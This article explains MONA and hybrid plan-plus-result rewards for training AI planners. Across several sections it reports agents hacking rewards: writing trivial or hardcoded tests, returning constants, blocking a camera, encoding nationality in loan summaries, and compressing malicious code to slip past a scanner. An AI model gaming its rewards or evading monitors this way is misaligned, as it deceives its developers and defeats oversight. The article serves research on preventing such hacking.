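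By about step 500, the ordinary agent was typically writing one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it tested its code on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent's code returned a constant.

The ordinary agent had higher apparent performance than the MONA agent, measured by each agent's own tests, but lower true performance, measured by separate tests that neither had seen. These results are averages over ten training runs per method. The paper plots both scores over training but doesn't give their final values.

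The sorting problem does allow an exact comparison of rewards. Correct code and code that returns the list unchanged both pass all ten copies of the test, but the wrong code's reward is 0.016 higher because it is eight characters shorter.

The size of MONA's true improvement means little in itself. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to ignore that instruction.

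### Why easy tests paid

In training, the test grade had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. Passing one more test out of ten was therefore worth as much as the entire grade. Suppose a problem is hard enough that the agent's code passes six of ten varied tests but all ten copies of an easy one. If every test is correct, and we ignore the length penalty and some small formatting rewards, the tests earn the following credit:

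| | Ten varied tests | One easy test, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted test grade | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code reward | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit under ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit under MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Giving the test grade more weight would not help here, because both sets of tests get the same grade. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the easy tests earn 0.4 more reward whatever the weight.

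Under MONA the two sets of tests score the same, and Filan asked why the agent didn't drift toward easy tests anyway. Lindner thinks the main reason is that the grader slightly favored more thorough tests, although it was told to check correctness. The researchers never tried a grader that checked only correctness. A slight preference can be enough under MONA because the code reward no longer pushes the agent toward easy tests.

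The same reasoning applies to any planner rewarded for results. It can get more reward by choosing a plan that works better, or one that makes the result easier to achieve or makes it look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a diagram of cause and effect. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run from the plan through every later situation and reward, while in MONA they end at the current step.

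An overseer can avoid rewarding a trick without recognizing it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that sends malicious software to make money, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. If developers penalize the agent whenever the scanner finds something, ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who has never thought about compression has no reason to rate the compressed version higher, so MONA gives the agent no incentive to learn the trick.

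The experiments support this explanation. Both agents tried multi-step tricks during training, but only the ordinary agent adopted them. In a simpler environment, an agent that always cheated at the start of MONA training learned to stop.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A planner can still earn approval by making a bad plan look good, as the shopping chatbots did with their false claims. In the programming experiment, agents sometimes wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty of 0.002 per character made this lower the total reward, because the penalty for an extra line of more than 50 characters is larger than the reward for the one test in ten that it passes.

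### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

The paper's other two environments show the same pattern. In one, the agent summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers had made the correct answer depend entirely on the applicant's nationality, which the summary was not supposed to reveal. Without that information, the best possible average score was 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that, while the ordinary agent scored higher by hinting at nationality through the tone of its summaries. In the other environment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the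 final figures from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent did it as intended in 99.9 percent and never cheated. Ignoring a small penalty per move, the ordinary agent's apparent score averages about 1.91, but its true score, which subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding one, averages about 0.08. Both of the MONA agent's scores are about 1.

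### When approval depends on results

A developer might want to test a plan by running it before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in their loan experiment. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let it make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval. The agent quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model accepted applicants of one nationality and rejected those of the other.

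Even when the executor is frozen, a planner trained on its results can learn to steer it toward a flaw in how those results are scored.

A very accurate forecast can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer of the loan agent relies on a prediction market, where traders bet on the reward. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why it will succeed. Farquhar and colleagues see a similar danger in RLHS, which collects ratings after a simulated result. They prefer an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next.

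### What the overseer cannot foresee

Approving a first step without rewarding the final result depends heavily on the overseer's foresight. People in Planorama were poor at predicting which plans would help them, and experts did no better than chance at picking the more effective research idea. A planner trained on approval like theirs might still write plans that fail, even if it never rigs a result.

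Filan also raised a 2020 argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. Someone who approves the first paragraph of a book because they expect the finished book to sell well may not realize that it will sell well as propaganda. Filan concluded that MONA is safe unless the overseer foresees the high reward without understanding the trick behind it.

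Lindner accepted that this can happen, especially with prediction markets, but considered it unlikely with human judgment because someone would have to be very good at predicting a result but bad at seeing how it comes about. Lindner also argued that a planner is unlikely to stumble on the first step of an elaborate trick unless that step already looks better than the alternatives.

The opposite problem arises when the overseer doesn't understand a good plan. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, this limitation would have no benefit, because winning is what the designers want and the score can't be rigged.

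They reply that MONA can still surpass its overseer. They prove this for one kind of approval, the average result if an expert took over after the agent's step. An agent that always takes the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval will do at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. The expert may never think of a step but can still judge it correctly once the agent proposes it.

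The proof assumes that the approval is accurate, which is uncertain when the raters are human. It also values each step as if the expert, not the agent, would carry out the rest, so the executor is again an imagined one. Such approval will undervalue a plan that the real executor could carry out but the expert could not.

Lindner uses research proposals as an example of how judging is easier than inventing. Lindner often recognizes that a student's proposal is a great idea without having been able to come up with it. But an idea that experts find promising may still fail, as the executed research projects showed.

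For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues would rather monitor agents and fix reward hacking as it appears than use MONA. They intend MONA for much more capable agents, whose tricks people might not be able to detect, and they think it is reasonable to lose some brilliant plans in order to avoid harmful ones.

### How large is the cost?

The paper's main experiments can't show how much performance MONA gives up on ordinary tasks, because the researchers built each environment around a way to cheat. The loan experiment roughly illustrates how such a loss could happen. Cash flow alone gave the right answer for 70 percent of applications, and nationality gave it for all of them. MONA gave up those 30 percentage points, as intended. If the clue had been a legitimate sign of risk that the overseer didn't appreciate, MONA would have lost useful accuracy.

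Farquhar and colleagues also tested weaker foresight in the camera environment by adding random errors to the approval, which made the agent do the task less reliably. Letting the agent learn from rewards several steps ahead made up for this, but the cheating returned when it learned from rewards too far ahead. Lindner recalled that the safe range was roughly 5 to 15 steps in episodes of up to 50, and that this range shrank as the approval got worse.

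Lindner acknowledged that random errors are the easy case. Errors that all raters share could do more harm, but Lindner hopes people will correct them once someone points them out.

Heath tested replacing the overseer with a trained model. In the original experiment, approval came from an ideal policy that the researchers had trained on the true goal, which nobody would have in practice. Heath instead trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with ideal approval.

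Most of that drop may have nothing to do with the approval. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents trained for about a million, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The second classifier had to learn from examples of cheating, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can identify the cheating.

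Filan proposed a cleaner test, which would train a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur player and see how much stronger than the amateur it becomes. Comparing it with a program trained on wins and losses would show how much weaker a program is when trained only on approval. Lindner liked the idea and thought open-source versions of AlphaGo had made it feasible, but was more eager to see MONA tried on realistic agents. The team had attempted more complex coding tasks at the start of the project, but the language models of the time explored too poorly for any kind of reinforcement learning to work on those tasks.

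## Rewards that combine a plan score with measured results

MONA keeps results out of the planner's reward, so the planner gets nothing extra when a plan works better than the overseer expected. Hybrid schemes base the reward on both a plan score and measured results. Decades ago, economists worked out when such a mix is worthwhile for employers who can't see how hard someone works.

### When a second signal helps

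In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) considers an employer who sees a payoff x, which depends partly on a worker's effort a and partly on chance. The employer could also base pay on another signal y, such as a supervisor's report. Holmstrom proves that y is worth using if and only if it is informative, meaning that it reveals something about effort that the payoff doesn't. It is uninformative when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

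f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

When effort appears only in the factor without y, y adds no information about effort once the payoff is known. In every other case, a contract that uses y can make both sides better off, however noisy y is, as long as y costs nothing to collect.

One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also break down because of a part the repairman doesn't control. If the employer can see which part failed, the best contract pays more for the same running time when it was that part. A planner is in a similar position when a sound plan fails because the robot drops a can.

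By this standard, even poor plan ratings can be worth using. A score is especially informative when several runs end in the same result. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to fix software, uses a rubric score to distinguish failed runs that came close to the faulty code from those that didn't. A consistently wrong score, such as those from Planorama's reward models for the agent, also counts as informative, because a developer who knows about the error can reverse the ranking.

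The theory applies only partly to planners. Holmstrom's worker dislikes risk, so the employer has to pay more when pay is noisy. A planner in training doesn't dislike risk, so noise just means that more runs are needed. With enough runs, measured results alone would be sufficient, unless the planner can manipulate them. The theory also assumes that the worker chooses only how hard to work, whereas a planner can learn to write whatever the rater likes.

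The theorem also does not guarantee that a simple formula will work. Holmstrom points out that an informative signal may not help if the employer considers only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones. A weighted sum of plan score and result is a linear contract. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* adds that the principle can fail when a mathematical shortcut in the original proof is invalid, but that for signals the paper calls globally informative, it fails only in rare, finely balanced cases.

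### Weights, noise and bias

Suppose a plan succeeds about half the time. A single run then misses the plan value by 50 percentage points. Suppose also that the plan score is typically off by 25 points, equally often in either direction, and that its errors have nothing to do with luck in the runs. The most accurate average of the two gives the plan score a weight of

σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σₚ²)

where σᵣ is the typical error of the measured success rate and σₚ is the typical error of the plan score.

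| Runs per plan | Typical error of the measured rate | Best weight on the plan score | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 80% | 22 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 44% | 17 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 17% | 10 points |

The plan score is very useful when each plan gets one run, and adds little after twenty.

These weights assume that the plan score is right on average. Raters expect plan A from the start of this reference to succeed 90 percent of the time, but it succeeds 40 percent of the time. They expect plan B to succeed 70 percent of the time, and it succeeds 65 percent of the time. With a weight of 80 percent on the plan score, A's combined score is 80 and B's is 69, so the planner learns to prefer the worse plan. With the weight for twenty runs, A's combined score is 48 and B's is 66, so the better plan scores higher.

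Adding raters can make the problem worse, because the formula treats agreement among raters as accuracy and these raters share the same mistake. The average of 100 independent raters would scatter by only 2.5 points, so the formula would give it a weight of 95 percent even after twenty runs. A would then average 88 and B 70.

Giving the plan score less weight reduces the effect of the raters' errors without removing it, and also reduces the influence of their correct judgments. A better remedy is to run a sample of plans, measure how far the ratings are off for each kind of plan, and subtract that error from the plan scores. An error that is the same for every plan needs no correction, because it doesn't change their order. The correction has to be repeated as the planner changes, since training may lead it to write new kinds of plans that the raters misjudge in new ways.

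### TraceLift: a plan score multiplied by uplift

Another approach weights the plan score by the measured results. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a training method called TraceLift. The planner writes a short piece of reasoning about a programming or math problem. A frozen executor reads it and produces the code or the answer, which an automatic checker marks right or wrong.

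The executor also attempts the problem K times with the plan and K times without it. The difference between the two success rates is the plan's uplift, and the planner's reward is

reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × plan score × uplift

Success is 1 or 0, the plan score runs from 0 to 1, and K was 3 in the main experiments. This is what the uplift term adds to the reward for a well-written plan and a badly written one:

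| Measured uplift | Plan score 0.9 | Plan score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1/3 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1/3 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Good writing increases the reward if the plan helps and increases the penalty if the plan does harm. The larger penalty makes some sense, because a reviewer might easily approve a convincing plan that misleads the executor. But it also means that a planner with nothing useful to offer can reduce its penalty by writing badly.

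If the executor already succeeds every time on a problem without a plan, uplift can't be positive, so a plan earns no bonus and at most 0.5 for success. If the executor always fails without a plan, a plan with a score of 0.9 that makes it succeed every time earns 0.95.

Suppose the executor succeeds 30 percent of the time without a plan, and the scores for plans A and B are the success rates that raters imagine. These are the average rewards:

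| | Plan A (score 0.9, succeeds 40%) | Plan B (score 0.7, succeeds 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × success + 0.5 × plan score | 0.65 | 0.675 |
| TraceLift | 0.245 | 0.448 |

Adding the plan score nearly cancels B's advantage, while multiplying the score by uplift preserves most of it. TraceLift can still give a higher reward to a less successful plan. A plan with a score of 0.9 that succeeds 60 percent of the time would receive a reward of 0.435, while one with a score of 0.2 that succeeds 70 percent of the time would receive 0.39.

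TraceLift multiplies the plan score by uplift, which is the success rate with the plan minus the baseline success rate without one. A high plan score therefore raises the reward when uplift is positive and lowers it when uplift is negative. TraceLift trains with GRPO, which samples several plans for the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If those plans share one measured baseline, subtracting it would not change their order without the multiplication by the plan score.

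With K = 3, uplift is also very noisy. If the executor succeeds half the time with or without a plan, the true uplift is zero, but the measured uplift is typically off by 41 points and is negative about a third of the time. These errors average out only over many plans.

### Where TraceLift's plan scores come from

Han and colleagues trained TraceLift's reward model on plan ratings from another model, not from people. They took 6,000 problems with sound reasoning and had a model insert errors into the reasoning, such as a missing edge case or a wrong operation. A model then scored each version from 0 to 10 on five criteria. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether human plan ratings would work in the same formula.

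In 99 percent of pairs from 299 math problems held out from training, the reward model scored the sound reasoning above a version with inserted errors. But those errors came from the same process as the training examples, and a planner's own mistakes may look different. The labels also measure only the quality of the reasoning, which is just part of what makes a plan useful to a particular executor.

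### What each part of the reward contributed

Han and colleagues trained planners with different rewards and tested them with the same frozen executor. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over all the problems in four programming benchmarks:

| Reward in training | Code accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 50.49 |
| Results only | 52.28 |
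| Results plus plan score, without uplift | 51.55 |
| Plan score × uplift only | 52.69 |
| Full TraceLift reward | 54.89 |

Adding the plan score without the uplift term worked slightly worse than using results alone. Han and colleagues explain that reasoning can be coherent but too abstract for the executor to use, and this reward still credits it. Using only the uplift term gives a bonus to a plan that raises the success rate from zero to one in three, even though most attempts still fail.

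The benchmarks have about 1,200 problems, and one of them repeats another's problems with stricter tests, so differences of a point or so could easily be due to chance. The advantage of the full reward over results alone is more convincing because it appeared on all four code benchmarks and all four math benchmarks with each of three models. The average gains were 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 points on math.

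The TraceLift reward's largest math gain, 4.5 points, came when the researchers trained the planner with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The gain shrank to 1.8 points when they trained all of the model's parameters. On code, the gain hardly changed, but training all the parameters improved the results-only planner by 5.6 points, about twice as much as switching to the TraceLift reward did.

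TraceLift also runs the executor up to seven times per plan, compared with once for the results-only reward, so some of its advantage might come from measuring success more accurately. Another experiment, in which Han and colleagues replaced the trained reward model with an ordinary language model that scored plans against the same rubric, makes this less likely. The ordinary model gave 573 of 600 plans a perfect score, so the reward was almost the same as success plus uplift with no plan score. Accuracy was 51.5 percent, lower than with the results-only planner, despite the extra runs. The plan score seems to help, but only if it distinguishes between plans.

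More runs per plan (K) did not steadily improve the planner. Accuracy was 53.75 percent with K = 1, 54.89 with K = 3 and 53.18 with K = 5. Chance is a simpler explanation than the one Han and colleagues suggest, which is that heavier averaging weakens the contrast between plans. The biggest drop from K = 3 to K = 5, on the benchmark HumanEval, was nine of 164 problems. A plan's expected reward is also the same for every K, and a less noisy measurement of it would normally help.

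One HumanEval problem shows how a plan can mislead an executor. The code has to count the vowels in a word, treating "y" as a vowel only at the end. The planner trained on results alone could list "y" among the vowels and then add a separate rule for a final "y", so the executor might count a final "y" twice. TraceLift's planner listed the five ordinary vowels and handled the final "y" separately. Its plans were also shorter, averaging 136 tokens (short pieces of text) compared with 166, so longer plans don't explain its better results.

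### How a planner could game uplift

A planner can't inflate its uplift by making the baseline worse, because the executor is frozen and never sees the plan in the baseline runs. But it can raise uplift by doing the executor's work, for example by putting the finished code in the plan for the executor to copy. The rubric for programming problems therefore penalizes plans that give away the implementation.

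However, a low plan score is weak protection against cheating. In TraceLift, it can remove a cheating plan's bonus but not its reward for success. Suppose the executor follows a plan to write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The plan receives 0.5 for passing the tests, even if the reward model gives it a score of 0. A legitimate plan with a score of 0.9 that raises the success rate from 30 to 50 percent receives an average of 0.34.

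### EAGLET: helping a strong and a weak executor

EAGLET, the planner that raised GPT-5's score by only 3.6 points, learned from uplift without any plan score. Si and colleagues ran each plan with two frozen executors built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The expert had extra training on the tasks and the novice did not. Each executor attempted the task once with the plan and once without it. If the plan improved the result, it earned

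(1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

where n is the number of steps without the plan, m is the number with it, and α is 0.2. Otherwise it earned 0. The planner's reward was the sum for the two executors, plus a point for correct formatting. A plan that helped one executor and saved it three steps would earn 1.73 from that executor, and one that helped but took three extra steps would earn 0.58.

Using two executors makes it harder for a planner to tailor its plans to just one of them. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, raised its average score from 75.5 to 82.2 out of 100 with the trained planner's help. Developers could also try each plan with a larger pool of executors and use item response theory to separate the plan's effect from the executors' effects.

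A harmful plan earns 0, the same as a useless one, whereas TraceLift would deduct points. The missing penalty matters less if a task can only succeed or fail, because the average rewards still rank plans in the right order, leaving aside the step bonus. Suppose an executor succeeds half the time alone. A plan that lowers this to 30 percent will appear to help in 15 percent of comparisons, a plan with no effect in 25 percent, and a plan that raises it to 70 percent in 35 percent.

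When tasks give partial credit, the formula can give a higher reward to a plan that completes less of the task. Suppose an executor completes half of a task in 20 steps without help. A plan that helps it complete 51 percent in 10 steps earns 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. A plan that helps it complete the whole task in 20 steps earns 1. Two of the three sets of tasks in the study give partial credit, but Si and colleagues tested different values of α on the third, a set of household tasks with no partial credit, where this problem can't arise. Even there, a large α lowered the score slightly.

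Like TraceLift, EAGLET gives no reward for help that an executor doesn't need. The expert completed about 85 percent of familiar household tasks without help, so most plans for those tasks could earn a reward only by improving the novice's result. A plan that just let the expert finish sooner would earn nothing for the expert's run, because the step bonus applies only when the result improves.

Si and colleagues also trained a planner on the novice's completion rate alone, which removed the baseline, the expert and the step bonus from the reward at once. On the household tasks with GPT-4.1 as the executor, this planner scored 81.5, compared with 84.0 for the full reward and 75.5 for no plan. Removing only the step bonus gave 83.2, so the bonus accounts for about a third of the 2.5-point gain. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from the baseline and how much from the expert.

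### Averaging over the choices below a plan

A plan can fail because of a later choice that has little to do with it. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) addresses this with nested rollouts, which try several later choices under each plan and average the results.

The planner splits a task into subtasks for a team of AI workers, then writes a collaboration plan for how the workers should handle each subtask, for example alone, by debate or with a reviewer. In training, it writes several ways to split the task and several collaboration plans for each split. The score of a split is the average result of all the collaboration plans under it. The score of a collaboration plan is its result compared with those of the other plans under the same split.

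Suppose the planner tries two splits with three collaboration plans each:

| | Results of the three collaboration plans | Average | Credit for the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Split 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

If the planner had run only the successful plan under split 2 and the failed one under split 1, it would have wrongly credited split 2. With nested rollouts, the successful plan under split 2 still gets credit (+0.67), but the split does not. This method estimates plan value from six runs without a rater. However, the executor here includes the planner's own later choices, so the value of a split changes as the planner gets better at making those choices.

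Scoring the two decisions separately raised the average over eight benchmarks from 49.6 to 51.9, with the same number of training runs. This was the most effective change Wu and Lu tested. They then multiplied the reward for collaboration plans by a factor that shrinks with each call to a worker. Calls fell from 7.8 to 5.4 per task, and the average score fell only to 51.5. Because the factor multiplies the reward, a failed run still gets 0 however few calls it makes, so the planner can't increase its reward by doing nothing.

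Averaging removes credit for lucky combinations but does not stop every kind of gaming. A split that exploits a flaw in the final check may succeed under every collaboration plan and get full credit.

### Rewarding the search without checking the answer

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers can't measure success automatically. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) presents RLTR, a method from Tencent for such tasks. The planner decides which web searches and calculations to run, and a separate model writes the answer from the results. Another model judges whether the planner's tool calls were complete enough for the question. The planner's reward is the average of several such judgments, minus penalties for repeated or faulty calls. The final answer doesn't affect the reward, so the planner isn't penalized if the other model summarizes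 its search results badly.

This resembles a plan rating because it judges whether the steps should be enough, without checking their results. *PEARL* (2026) also rewards a planner for its choice of tools, but compares each step with a reference plan. Someone must supply that reference plan, and a different plan that works equally well can receive less reward.

Li and colleagues compared RLTR with training a single model on another model's judgments of its final answers. On 855 difficult factual questions in Chinese, accuracy rose from 45.2 to 51.6 percent with an 8-billion-parameter planner and from 40.0 to 45.6 percent with a smaller one. These accuracy gains are more informative than the 8 to 12 percent gains they report for planning, because they measured planning with the same kind of completeness judgment they used as the reward.

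They also checked the reward against human labels for 925 samples. The completeness judgments agreed with people 74.6 percent of the time, and the final-answer judgments agreed 65.3 percent of the time. This difference does not clearly show that the completeness judge is better, because the human labels were mostly positive. The published accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections) imply that people approved at least 70 percent of the samples, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them at least that often. By the same calculation, the completeness judge correctly rejected only about 5 percent of the samples, compared with about 10 percent for the answer judge.

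A planner can easily game a lenient judge of completeness by adding searches that look relevant until the judge approves. A penalty for repeated calls doesn't apply to searches that are different but useless. In training, the RLTR planner learned to use its tools more than the model trained on answers did. The reward didn't require the extra calls to be useful, though the better final answers suggest that many were.

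### A plan score first, then results

Developers can also use the two signals one after the other. In *WebAnchor*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained web-search agents at Alibaba in two stages. In the first, a model scored the agent's opening plan against a rubric, and training adjusted only that plan. In the second, the agent earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

A language model drafted the rubric for this plan score from successful and failed runs, and human annotators corrected items that were ambiguous or wrong. Yu and colleagues revised the rubric until a successful plan outscored a failed one at least 80 percent of the time and a measure of agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.75. A check against outcomes like this would have exposed the raters' mistake about plan A.

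The study also included a version that used final answers as the reward in both stages. It is close to a direct comparison of a plan score with results for training the same opening plan. These are the percentages of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter agent on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training on answers | Answers in both stages | Rubric, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 33.0 | 38.5 | 37.8 |
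| BrowseComp | 6.3 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 17.5 | 16.4 | 23.8 |
| XBench | 40.7 | 37.7 | 45.0 |

Training that started with the rubric beat training that started with final answers in 10 of 12 comparisons across three agent sizes. One likely reason is that the rubric can distinguish between plans even when every attempt at a question fails. With a success rate of 6 percent, eight attempts all fail about 60 percent of the time, and the planner then can't learn anything from the final answers.

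This order also limits reward gaming. A planner can learn to exploit the rubric in the first stage, but in the second it gets no reward unless it finds the answer. However, it may enter the second stage with a narrow style of plan and rarely try anything else.

### Review before execution

A plan score can also improve an agent without training it. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent in Jules, the company's coding agent. This critic reviews and revises every plan that would otherwise run without human approval, before Jules executes any code. Google reports that the critic reduced task failure rates by 9.5 percent. If 20 percent of tasks had failed before, about 18 percent would fail afterward, but Google doesn't give the original rate. Because the critic also rewrites plans, the figure doesn't show how well it can tell good plans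 from bad ones.

In training, a developer can make the reward conditional on review, which is called gating, to stop a good result from making up for an unacceptable plan. In the simplest form, the planner receives the measured result if its plan passes review and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the reward were instead a weighted sum, with 0.8 on the result and 0.2 on the review. A plan that has the executor loosen the tests would always pass them, so it would score 0.8 even if the reviewer gave it 0. An honest plan with a full review score that succeeds half the time would average 0.6. With a gate, the cheating plan scores 0 and the honest one averages 0.5.

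Rubric designers use gates for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion, so that extra merits can't offset the failure. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, gives 0 to work that fails a mandatory criterion, such as a financial model with the wrong discount rate, and at least 0.40 to work that passes them all. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, gets the same effect in some tasks by subtracting a full point for each failed mandatory criterion and setting a minimum score of 0.

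A gate can also stop an agent from earning reward by doing nothing. In some of the tasks in *Anchor* (2026), an agent must repair a broken plan while changing as little as possible. Without a gate, an agent that changed nothing would score well, so the gate gives 0 to any agent that hasn't repaired the plan.

Developers can also change when each score counts. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training models that judge text, uses reasoning quality to rank correct judgments but never ranks a wrong judgment above a correct one. *Plan Before Search* (2026) does roughly the reverse, counting the plan score only when the final answer earns no reward. Holmstrom describes a similar arrangement in which an employer pays for extra information only after a bad result.

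Here is what these arrangements would pay if the plan score and the result were each simply good or bad, and the plan score could add at most 0.5:

| | Good plan, success | Good plan, failure | Bad plan, success | Bad plan, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plan must pass first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result must pass first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plan counts only after failure | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

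Methods of combining the two scores differ most in how they treat a plan that looks bad but succeeds. The agent may have cheated or been lucky, or the reviewer may have misjudged the plan. Requiring the plan to pass review first makes sense if cheating is the main worry, but it would discard many good plans if reviewers are often wrong, as the experts who compared research ideas were.

Each arrangement can also be gamed in its own way. If the plan counts only after failure, a planner that can't solve a task can still earn reward by writing a plan that scores well. *Plan Before Search* scores a plan by how closely the agent's later reasoning matches the plan's wording. An agent could score well by copying the plan word for word, so the method gives full marks to any match above a threshold, and closer copying earns nothing more.

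If a plan must pass review before its result is rewarded, a planner that cheats has to find a trick that the reviewer misses. The result still counts toward its reward, so the planner has an incentive to look for such a trick, and MONA was designed to remove that incentive. In the example with the loosened tests, suppose reviewers also reject one honest plan in five by mistake. The honest plan then earns an average reward of 0.4, so reviewers have to catch the trick more than 60 percent of the time to keep cheating from earning more.

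A strict gate can also leave the planner with too little to learn from. If 5 percent of its early plans pass review and a fifth of those succeed, only 1 percent of plans earn a reward. With eight plans per task, about 92 percent of tasks would produce no reward. A developer could begin with a lenient gate and tighten it as the plans improve, but the planner might meanwhile learn the tricks that the gate was meant to stop.
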